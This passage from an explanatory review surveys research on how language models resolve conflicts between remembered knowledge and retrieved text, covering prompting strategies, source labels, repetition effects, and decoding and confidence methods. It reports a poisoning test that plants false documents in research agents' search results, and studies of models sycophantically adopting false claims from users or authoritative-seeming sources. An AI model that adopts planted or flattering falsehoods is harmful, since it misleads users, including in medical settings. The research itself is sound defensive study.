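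Prompts that ask whether the passage is true do better than prompts that ask whether it is sufficient, at least when the model knows the subject. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 false passages. With an ordinary prompt, it answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. A prompt that told it to override the text when the text conflicted with well-established facts raised this to 73.5%. A longer prompt raised it to 78.1%, in five steps:

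1. Extract the answer that the context supports.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and judge whether it contradicts established history or science.
5. Give the most reliable answer.

The content of the steps mattered more than their number. With five empty steps, such as restating the question and listing the names in it, accuracy was 40.1%, though replies in the wrong format may explain some of the drop. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 63.7%, about the same as no reasoning, and it lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points in three Claude models.

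The five-step prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy on true passages to 67.2%, from 84.9% with the ordinary prompt. If these figures are accurate, the five-step prompt gives more correct answers overall only when more than about 54% of the passages are false, and few systems have a collection with that many. Some of the prompt's gain on false passages may also be specific to the test, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those passages itself and many of them still contained evidence for the right answer.

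More reasoning does not reliably help either. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to medical questions that models had answered correctly, and measured how often the answer became wrong. Higher reasoning effort lowered this rate from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Outside evidence made a much bigger difference. On one set of very hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its correct answers to the false sentence when it worked alone, and 16.1% when it could search the web and compare sources. With the same tools, Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%. A model that checks outside sources can find out that a claim is false even if it didn't already know, which it can't do by rereading the passage.

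Search does not fully solve the problem. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents among the search results of research agents, which run many searches and write a report. They prompted the agents to treat each finding as unverified until another source supported it. In one agent framework tested with three models, this lowered the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%. All three models had identified the documents as misleading when asked to verify them individually, so the agents failed to apply a check that their models could perform.

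### Telling the model to trust its memory

If context priority displaces correct answers, the natural alternative is memory priority. In their Adversarial-Aware prompt, Lai and Huang warn the model that the passage may be "deliberately misleading" and tell it to give its own knowledge precedence. They tell it to treat the passage as probably wrong if the two conflict, and to use the passage cautiously if it has no knowledge of the topic.

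On the earlier events, the Adversarial-Aware prompt restored most of the correct answers that Verify had displaced. GPT-5.1 gave the correct answer again on 546 of its 552 displaced items (98.9%) and o4-mini on 611 of 707 (86.4%). DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 82.5%. Every model's accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline. The prompt also corrected most cases where a model had failed in opposite ways on the same question. GPT-5.1 answered 184 of its 186 such questions correctly with both passages.

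The restoration rates somewhat overstate the prompt's benefit. Displaced answers are by definition ones the model got right under Baseline, so returning to Baseline would restore all of them. The improvement over Baseline better measures what the new prompt adds. The table shows false-answer adoption on the earlier events. The Verify figures come from adding the reported changes to the Baseline rates.

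| Model | Known items: Baseline | Known items: Verify | Known items: Adversarial-Aware | Unknown items: Baseline | Unknown items: Verify | Unknown items: Adversarial-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 84.5% |
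| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% | 76.4% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% | 53.8% | 94.9% | 44.0% |

The improvement is large in some models. On known items, the questions a model could answer correctly without a passage, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer less than half as often as it did under Baseline. This is striking because Baseline already instructs the model to give the answer it believes is correct, so the two prompts differ mainly in how strongly they favour memory. Even with the stronger wording, GPT-4.1 mini repeated the planted answer on more than half of its known items.

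On the 902 later questions, Lai and Huang tried the prompt only on o4-mini. The model adopted the false answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% under Baseline and 95.6% under Verify. This time, accuracy with true passages fell 2.5 points below Baseline, the same loss as with Verify. Under Soft, the gentler form of memory priority, o4-mini adopted the false answer even less often, at 69.0%. But Lai and Huang did not test Soft with true passages, so the lower rate may have come with a larger loss of correct answers.

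Knowledge-Anchor was less successful. It tells the model to work out its own answer first, then read the passage, and to keep its answer if the two conflict. On the same questions, o4-mini adopted the false answer 84.1% of the time, slightly more than with Baseline, and its accuracy with true passages did not change significantly. As with prompts for two answers, telling the model to use its memory first probably has little effect in a single call. The test also put this prompt at a disadvantage, because o4-mini could answer only about a tenth of the later questions from memory and so usually had no answer to keep. Knowledge-Anchor might do better on questions about earlier events, but Lai and Huang did not test it on those.

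The newest model in FutureBench is GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and Lai and Huang did not record the exact versions they used. The nearest evidence on later models comes from MedMisBench. Zhou and colleagues warned Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B that the added medical text might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading. With the warning, the share of correct answers that a false sentence overturned fell by 10.1 to 14.0 points. Without it, that share was 65.0% for Gemini and 39.9% for Claude on the full benchmark, so a warning leaves most of the problem in place. Unlike Adversarial-Aware, the warning did not explicitly give memory priority, and a clear rule might work better than a caution. It is not yet known whether today's strongest models still lose correct answers under a prompt like Verify.

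### When the memory is wrong

Prioritizing a model's memory over the text is dangerous because the memory can be out of date. If a model's memory has Barack Obama as president and the model is given a newspaper from 2018, a prompt like Adversarial-Aware would lead it to treat the newspaper as probably wrong.

FutureBench is a poor test of this danger because its questions concern events on specific dates, and the answers, such as whom Biden nominated in December 2020, do not change. A model may not know the answer, but it will seldom remember one that used to be true. Models would have many more outdated memories about current office-holders, prices, laws or software, and giving priority to memory would probably do much more harm on those questions.

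FutureBench also contains other kinds of wrong memories, but the results count both these and abstentions as unknown items. The two groups will probably respond very differently to memory priority. A model that abstains when answering from memory can still use the passage, but under Adversarial-Aware, one that is confident in a wrong answer will probably reject a true passage that would have corrected it.

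The small change in accuracy with true passages is only partly reassuring, because Lai and Huang measured it from Baseline, which already favours memory. The change doesn't include true passages that a model already rejected under Baseline. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was right only 77.4% of the time under Baseline with true passages about earlier events, and some of its errors may have occurred because wrong memories overrode the text.

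Giving memory priority could greatly reduce accuracy in fields that models know poorly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that a model's own answers were wrong on 60% of a set of questions about housing law, and that when a model recalls the same wrong fact every time, nothing in its responses reveals the error. A direct test would take the questions that a model answers wrongly in the no-context probe, supply true passages, and compare accuracy under Adversarial-Aware and Passage-first. The difference would show how much accuracy is lost by giving memory priority when it is wrong. ClashEval includes cases of this kind.

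## Telling the model where the text comes from

A developer can label each passage in the prompt with its source, such as a government registry, a newspaper, a social media account or the user, and leave the model to weigh the passage accordingly. A rule such as context priority treats every passage alike, whereas labels allow the model to give a registry more weight than an unknown social media account. Labels can improve answers only if the model responds to them and they are a good guide to how often texts of that kind are right.

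### Invented facts from invented sources

To isolate the effect of the label, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on conflicting facts about invented entities such as people, buildings and products. Each of the 7,440 conflicts consists of two tables that differ in a single entry. In one example, a table from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and a second table, labelled "No source available", gives 14 August 1987. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about the date. Sarah Kim and the registry are both invented, so the model has no memory of her date of birth or of that particular registry's reliability.

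The researchers measure how much the labels change the model's answer. Let *P*(A) be the probability that the model gives to table A's answer, scaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The source preference is:

*SP* = *P*(A, with source labels) − *P*(A, without source labels)

As an illustration, suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither table has a source label. When the table with that date is labelled as the registry's and the other as a social media user's, the probability rises to 70%, so *SP* is +15 points. Many models favour a table because of its position, so the researchers run every pair in both orders. If the reversed order gives 35% without labels and 44% with them, *SP* is +9 points, and the average is +12. In the reversed order the model still picks the 1987 date, although the labels raised the probability of the registry's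 date.

The models clearly ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A named person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

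Nothing in these prompts shows which date is right, so a model might abstain. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without source labels. The labels had no consistent effect on the other six. With labels, the probability of abstaining fell from 59.4% to 45.8% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but rose from 46.2% to 55.9% in the 14-billion-parameter version.

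### When the weaker source appears twice

Repetition can reverse the ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media in three ways, and measured how far each shifted the models' preference from what it was with one table from each source.

| Social media's version of the fact | Average change in preference | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
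| One table, naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating the text therefore had a large effect, while adding a second source had little. This matters for search tools because several retrieved passages may come from one article (*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2026). Source labels can help a program spot such copies before the model reads them. Removing duplicates would have been easy in this experiment because the tables were identical, but it is harder when websites reword the same story.

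The order of the passages can also influence a model, though it has nothing to do with credibility. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* estimated how much each passage contributed to a model's summary. When the passages described different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the contribution in Llama 3.1 8B.

Schuster and colleagues asked the models to assess the sources' credibility and told them that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

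Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept an unchanged copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, as the teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on 1,500 conflicts. The training minimises:

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher always receives the prompt without repetition. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second trains the student to give the same answer when one of the tables appears twice. The training conflicts used newspapers and named people, while the test used government and social media. The figures below are in points, and those after training also include the effect of a prompt to consider credibility.

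| Conflict | Preference for government: before | After | Effect of repetition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Before training, the effect of repetition was larger than the preference for government sources, so a second copy could reverse that preference. Training cut the effect of repetition by 79% in the first row and 78% in the second, which made it smaller than the preference in both. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference in the first row. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model, and a service that uses a commercial model may be unable to retrain it.

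### Stated and actual preferences

Models do not always favour the sources they call more credible when asked. Schuster and colleagues asked models, for example, whether the "Melvidra News Press" or "Matthew Chen" was more credible, with no conflicting facts in the prompt. They compared the stated preferences with the models' behaviour for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, favoured facts from younger people over facts from older ones, but rated older people as more credible when asked. Many of the reversals occurred where a model had behaved differently from the others, so the stated rankings look more uniform across models than their actual choices.

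Newer models can also recognise a reliable source without relying on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote prompts in which two sources disagree and described how often each source's earlier reports had proved correct. They then swapped the two track records and measured the effect on the model's choice. An effect of 100 points means that the model always chose the source with the better record, and 0 means that the swap changed nothing. In a separate request, they asked the model which source had the better record.

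| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

A low figure in the last column can mean that the model relied on something else. Independent evidence is also a good reason to believe a report, and GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports rested on it (70.2 points), while GPT-6 Sol hardly responded (0.7 points).

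Telling the model how to use the track record can help. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models the evidence as structured records, then added a principle for weighting it. The principle raised the effect of the swap by a further 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable change. Developers who label their sources should therefore also tell the model how to use the labels when it answers, and test whether its answers change.

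### When the model already has an answer

Both studies concern conflicts between documents, where the model has no remembered answer. The ranking may well carry over to conflicts with memory, but the size of the preferences probably does not. A shift of 12 points can decide between two dates that start out about equally likely, but if a model gives its remembered answer a probability of 99%, the same shift leaves that answer far ahead. The effect of repetition probably carries over in part, since Sun, Bai and Dredze found that repeating a passage also made models less likely to answer from memory.

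In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how memory, user claims and document claims together affect the answers of 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions covered common sense and school mathematics. One asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the right answer is a bank. A false claim from the user reads "The answer is department store, I assume." The document version ends with "documents say" instead. Each question appears in 13 versions: one with no claim, four with a single claim (from the user or a document, right or wrong), and eight with a claim from each, in either order.

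Li and colleagues then estimated an odds ratio for each source, which is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, the ratio was 70.0 for knowing the answer already, 10.5 for a correct claim from a document and 7.9 for a correct claim from the user. Memory's share of the total influence was therefore:

70.0 / (70.0 + 10.5 + 7.9) = 79%

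Memory's average share across all models and both question sets was much lower, at 44.3%. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, though usually not by much. On average, the user's odds ratio was about 0.9 times the document's. In the Llama family, the preference for documents appeared only after post-training, the stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant. The ratio of user to document influence was 1.19 before post-training and 0.85 after.

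These ratios measure the influence of correct claims, but models also favored documents over users when the claims were false. Models kept a correct answer 41% of the time when the user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. When the model was wrong and the claim was right, it accepted the correction 87% of the time from the user and 90% from a document. The document label thus made models 10 percentage points less likely to resist a false claim and 3 points more likely to accept a correction. The label could hardly have helped much here, because the experiment made documents right exactly as often as users.

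The label had almost no effect on average when the claim repeated details from the question, as in a sentence that describes the revolving door and adds "according to recent findings". With this wording, the ratio of user to document influence rose from about 0.85 to between 0.97 and 0.99. The influence of memory also fell. A label may therefore have less effect in ordinary prose than in tests with bare claims.

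Fine-tuning on all 13 versions made models reject more false claims, but also more true ones. Qwen3 8B kept its correct answers against false claims 67% of the time, up from 18%, but accepted 65% of corrections, down from 92%.

Most of those models are small or old. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar experiment on two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, added a claim that a plausible wrong option was correct, and attributed the same claim to different sources. A claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, changed the answer far more often than the user's own belief did. The user's belief had more effect than a claim from a neutral third party. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy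 as a percentage, the models followed the source more often as the percentage rose.

This is sensible behaviour if the labels are true, even though every claim in that test was false. In a further test, half the claims were corrections to answers that the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a trusted source's claim 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The label affected both models, but the difference between the models was much larger. Opus resisted the user well partly because it seldom changed its answer for any source, even a correct one.

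### False medical claims from trusted sources

Models can accept false medical information when it appears in a trusted source. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 models real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and short clinical cases written by doctors. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false information overall. They accepted almost 47% of it when it was in the hospital notes and 9% when it was in the Reddit posts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a discharge note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted the advice.

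The difference between 47% and 9% is not purely an effect of the source, because the hospital notes and the Reddit posts also differed in their claims and style. Training data may have included a popular myth many times, along with its refutation, but it can't have included a recommendation the researchers had just invented. The wording of the question gives more direct evidence about the effect of authority. Reuters reports that models agreed with false information more often when the prompt took an authoritative tone, as in "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation as valid."

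MedMisBench, the medical benchmark that adds a false sentence to questions a model has answered correctly, comes closer to testing the label. Zhou and colleagues gave each false claim one of three origins: an official document such as a clinical guideline or discharge note, a patient's own belief, or no source at all, with the claim stated as plain fact. Across 11 model configurations, the official claims overturned 69.5% of the correct answers, the plain statements 65.2% and the patients' claims 18.5%.

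An official label therefore added only about 4 points to a bare statement, while attributing the claim to a patient removed 47. Models seem to treat an unlabelled medical statement almost as if it were official, so labels may be most useful for marking doubtful text. Part of the 47-point drop may come from the grammar, because a sentence about what a patient believes can be true even if the belief is false. The model can accept that sentence and still give the right answer, much as "Bosco" was a true report of Bob's opinion.

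The kind of claim also made a large difference. False exceptions to a medical rule overturned 64.1% of correct answers and false numerical thresholds overturned 60.9%, compared with 20.9% for irrelevant but striking details. A panel of clinicians reviewed 89 responses to the false claims and judged that 34 were wrong, influenced by the claim and capable of serious harm.

### Labels that track reliability

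Source labels can improve accuracy when some sources are more reliable than the model's memory and others are less reliable. Suppose that half of a system's passages come from official bodies and are right 90% of the time, and the other half come from forum posts and are right 50% of the time. The model's memory is right 70% of the time on the questions covered by each group. Always following the text gives 70% correct answers, and so does always trusting memory. A model that uses the labels to follow official passages and otherwise answers from memory gets 80% right.

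That gain depends on the label being hard to fake. If false texts make up more than about 22% of the passages labeled official, memory becomes the better guide for those passages too. Faking a label can be as easy as writing a sentence. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially influenced by an answer from a lookup tool, but most followed the answer nearly as often when a user merely reported that a tool had returned it. A developer should therefore take the label from something the author of the text can't edit, such as the search system's own record of the web address, and tell the model to ignore any statement in a passage about where it came from.

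Even an accurate label helps only if the model works out what it implies. A date is a simple label, yet GPT-5, the best of the seven models tested in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, correctly answered only 68% of the questions about conflicts over time. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* reports that the effect of source labels within one retrieval system varied between datasets, so it is unclear when a model can use them to identify the authoritative passage.

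Omar and colleagues' discharge notes are a harder case, because the notes were real and only one line in each was false, so checking the label would not have exposed the error. One response is to have the model judge the content instead. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that read both text and images, and found that the name of a news outlet could outweigh the quality of an article's evidence when a model rated the article's credibility. An instruction to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced this effect by 89%. But such an instruction can help only when the text contains evidence, and Sarah Kim's two tables contain none. For a bare fact like her date of birth, the name of the registry is the only reason to prefer one answer to the other.

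## Choosing between the two answers

When a model's remembered answer differs from the one in the text and no user is there to decide, the system could choose based on the model's confidence. It would keep the remembered answer if confidence is high and otherwise take the answer in the text. Tests from 2024 showed that models already tend to do this, but the tendency is too weak to reliably keep them from abandoning correct answers.

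### How confidence and the size of an error matter

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, years, names and places. GPT-4o wrote each question from a web page, and the researchers then changed the answer in the page. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically. For instance, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

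The first two columns of figures cover cases where only the model's memory was right, and the last covers cases where only the text it was given was right. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Adopted the page's wrong answer | Accepted the page's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
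| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o adopted wrong answers almost twice as often. A model can therefore become much better at rejecting wrong answers without accepting fewer corrections. These models are old, and the benchmark contains far more errors than ordinary web pages, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

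The further an altered answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic drug olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 30 mg when given the original page and 45 mg when given a page altered to that dose, but returned to 20 mg when the altered page gave 3 mg or 300 mg. The models were therefore most likely to adopt small, plausible errors, which readers are also least likely to notice.

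Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the words of its no-context answer. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the page. This effect is weak, since a model that followed the page 90% of the time when it had no confidence in its memory would still follow it 45% to 80% of the time when it was certain. Telling GPT-4 to use its "reasonable judgment" made it follow pages less often and strengthened the effect of its confidence.

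In the remedy from Wu and colleagues, the model answers once with the page and once without it, and a program keeps the answer with the higher average word probability. On questions where at least one source was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. The comparison favours the page, because models give nearly all their answers based on the page a high probability. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared percentiles, which rank each answer's probability among other answers from the same source. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.4%, but the program also chose a wrong answer from memory over a correct one from the page about four times as often as before.

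### Reasoning about confidence, or applying a rule

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, gave the goal a name, situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether the context is right or wrong. They asked each question once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one, and averaged the two accuracies:

*SF* = (accuracy with correct contexts + accuracy with incorrect contexts) / 2

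If an incorrect context never helps, a model that answers 60% of the questions from memory can score at most (100 + 60) / 2 = 80.

The test used six datasets, including ClashEval and a new one called RedditQA, whose false contexts are real Reddit posts containing mistakes. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the RedditQA questions correctly with no context, but only 12.5% when given the mistaken posts and an ordinary prompt. Mistakes in real posts can evidently mislead a model as badly as text written for an experiment.

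Huang and colleagues compared two ways of using confidence. In the first, self-guided reasoning, the model weighs the sources itself:

1. It answers the question from memory and, under a separate prompt, from the context.
2. It judges how sure it is of the remembered answer by going through the facts behind it.
3. It checks the context against those facts.
4. It chooses an answer.

A shorter version only warns the model that the context may be wrong and tells it to use its own judgement. In the second, rule-based approach, the model again produces two answers, but a program chooses between them using a confidence score. The best rule kept the remembered answer if the model gave it a probability above 0.5, and otherwise used the contextual answer. The table shows average scores over the six datasets, along with the highest score each model's memory would allow.

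| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best rule | Best self-guided prompt | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.0 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 73.7 |

The stronger models did best when they reasoned for themselves, while Llama did better with the rule. One of Llama's failures shows why. It was asked which city Richard Daley had led as mayor for 21 years, and the false passage named Philadelphia. Llama correctly recalled that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years. It then said it had no information about his time as mayor of any other city, took the passage's detail as a sign that it was reliable, and answered "Philadelphia".

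Training reduced such failures. For each conflict, Huang and colleagues had Llama write an argument for the correct source, then told it the opposite and had it write an argument for the wrong one. Training on these pairs made the first kind of argument more likely and raised the score for step-by-step reasoning from 53.5 to 62.4. The score also rose by an average of 5.9 points on two datasets not used in training. In a smaller experiment, arguments written by GPT-4o worked less well than Llama's own on five of the six datasets, probably because they relied on facts missing from Llama's memory.

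The rules failed instead because a model's confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and still be useless for choosing. For example, a model that is right half the time and gives every answer a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The score also averages the two accuracies equally, which treats half of all contexts as wrong. On the trivia questions in the test, Llama with only the warning answered 90.0% correctly with true contexts and 23.3% with false ones. With the best rule, it scored 83.0% and 64.6%. Compared with the best rule, the warning gains 7.0 points on true contexts and loses 41.3 on false ones, so it gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 86% of the contexts are true. Which method is better for a particular system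 therefore depends on how often that system's text is right.

### The context prior

The context prior is the probability, in a given use, that an answer found in the text is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026) builds a theory of conflicts between memory and text around this probability. The theory starts by scoring a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as -1 and an abstention as 0.

If an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average. This is positive only when *q* is above 1/2, so a system should give its most probable answer in that case and abstain otherwise. The threshold depends on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer lost 4 points instead of 1, the system should answer only when *q* is above 4/5.

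Now take any fixed rule, such as always following the text. Let π be the context prior, *S*₁ the rule's average score when the text is right and *S*₀ its average score when the text is wrong. Its overall score is:

*S*(π) = π*S*₁ + (1 − π)*S*₀

This is a straight line when plotted against π. Suppose one rule scores +65 per 100 questions when the text is right and −65 when it is wrong, while a second rule ignores the text and scores −1 in both cases. These round numbers are close to what the paper measured for a mid-sized Qwen model. The first rule scores 130π − 65, so the two rules score equally when 130π − 65 = −1, or π ≈ 0.49.

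| Context prior | Follow the text | Use memory only | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −52 | −1 | Memory |
| 25% | −32.5 | −1 | Memory |
| 49% | −1 | −1 | Equal |
| 75% | +32.5 | −1 | Text |
| 90% | +52 | −1 | Text |

Someone who knows π can use memory when π is below 49% and the text when it is above. Always abstaining would score 0, slightly better than this model's memory. The best score from these two rules therefore follows a line that is flat at first and then rises. A system with evidence about individual questions can do better, because it can follow the text on some questions and not on others. Its best attainable score is a convex curve, one that bends upwards. A fixed rule's line can touch this curve at values of π where that rule is already the best choice, but it never rises above the curve.

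The argument also covers rules that examine every question carefully, such as those of Huang and colleagues. If a rule does not use π, its score is still a straight line, but the theory does not show how far that line lies below the curve. A model that could always tell which source was right would not need a prior, so the prior matters most where the evidence about individual questions is weak.

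The straight line also depends on the assumption that two uses of the system differ only in how often the text is right. If one collection contains crude errors and another contains subtle ones, the same rule will score differently on their wrong texts, so π alone won't predict its overall score.

### Why the size of a disagreement does not settle it

One way to avoid needing a prior is to let the amount of disagreement decide. Context-aware decoding (CAD) does not do this, but it supplies the machinery. It computes the probabilities of the next word twice, with and without the text, and strengthens whatever the text made more likely. If *p*(text) and *p*(no text) are the two probabilities of a word, its new score is proportional to:

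*p*(text) × (*p*(text) / *p*(no text))^α

CAD usually fixes α at 1 for questions. AdaCAD, a later version, recalculates α for each word as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This divergence measures how different the sets are, from 0 if they are identical to about 0.69 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose that without the text, a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90% and "Philadelphia" 10%, and that the false passage makes them equally likely. CAD raises "Philadelphia" to 90%. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.10, so AdaCAD raises "Philadelphia" only to about 56%. Both methods shift probability towards the text's answer, and AdaCAD shifts it more when the two sources disagree more.

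This works well when the text is reliable. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025) report in *CoCoA* that CAD raised Llama 3 70B's score on altered passages from 55.7% to 81.3%, but lowered its score on ordinary trivia questions from 90.2% to 54.6%. With AdaCAD, the model scored 70.1% on the altered passages and 88.8% on the trivia questions, avoiding most of the loss on trivia. However, these tests always counted the supplied passage's answer as correct, even when that answer had been altered, so they could not show how either method affects a correct memory when the passage is false.

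*Don't Pick a Winner* explains the problem using Bayes' rule. When the text and the model's memory disagree, the odds that the text is the right one are:

odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence if the text is right) / *P*(evidence if memory is right)

Suppose that, in a given system, the text is right twice as often as memory when they conflict. The odds before any evidence are then 2 to 1 for the text. Evidence that is three times as likely when memory is right changes the odds to 2 to 3, so memory becomes the better choice. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds at 2 to 1.

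The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of probabilities doesn't change it. A confident memory of Chicago against a text naming Philadelphia gives the same value as a confident memory of Philadelphia against a text naming Chicago. The measure could still be useful if one kind of conflict produced larger values on average, so the paper tested whether this happens.

Its benchmark, GRACE, pairs each question with four versions of a set of facts from the public database Wikidata. For the question of which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital, the facts can include the right answer (Victoria), omit it, replace it with a wrong one (Western Australia), or include both. The main tests use 675 questions in all four versions, for a total of 2,700 cases. They also present each question without any facts.

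When the facts in the text were wrong, the average weight that AdaCAD gave the first word was 0.345 on questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer unaided and 0.343 on questions it got wrong unaided. The size of the disagreement was therefore almost useless for telling whether the model's memory was right. It was somewhat larger with wrong facts than with right ones, at 0.335 against 0.284. A larger disagreement is thus a weak sign that the text is false, yet AdaCAD gives the text more weight when the disagreement is larger.

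The table shows results for the 267 questions where Llama's memory held the correct answer and the supplied facts were wrong. The plain reader is an ordinary prompt that lets the model use either source.

| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |

The plain reader's low error rate comes mostly from abstaining, since it recovered few of the answers Llama knew. CAD and AdaCAD recovered no more of them and turned many of the abstentions into wrong answers. When the facts in the text were right, AdaCAD scored highest of the methods tested, so it is a good choice for a trusted collection but a poor one if the collection is unreliable.

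The argument does not apply to every measure computed from the model's probabilities. Khandelwal and colleagues also measure how much more certain the model becomes after reading the text, which treats the two sources differently. But persuasive but false text can also make a model more certain, and they did not test that case.

### Notes, confidence and a prior

*Don't Pick a Winner* then builds a four-part system that supplies the missing evidence about what the model knows and the missing prior for the text.

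The model first receives the question and the supplied facts, with instructions to write notes on what it knows but not to answer yet. Each note is a short statement that confirms a supplied fact, contradicts one, adds another fact or links the facts to the answer. The model writes notes six times, and the system counts how many runs contain each note. For a question about the biologist Richard Dawkins, all six runs named Nikolaas Tinbergen as his doctoral adviser, while only one contained a false claim about who had advised Tinbergen.

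A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true, and how useful. About a fifth to a quarter of Qwen's notes were false, but only 2% to 3% of all its notes were both false and worded with confidence. The wording also reflects usefulness. If *p* is the probability that a note is true and *U* is the reward for stating it when it is, with a penalty of 1 for stating it when it is false, the stated confidence is:

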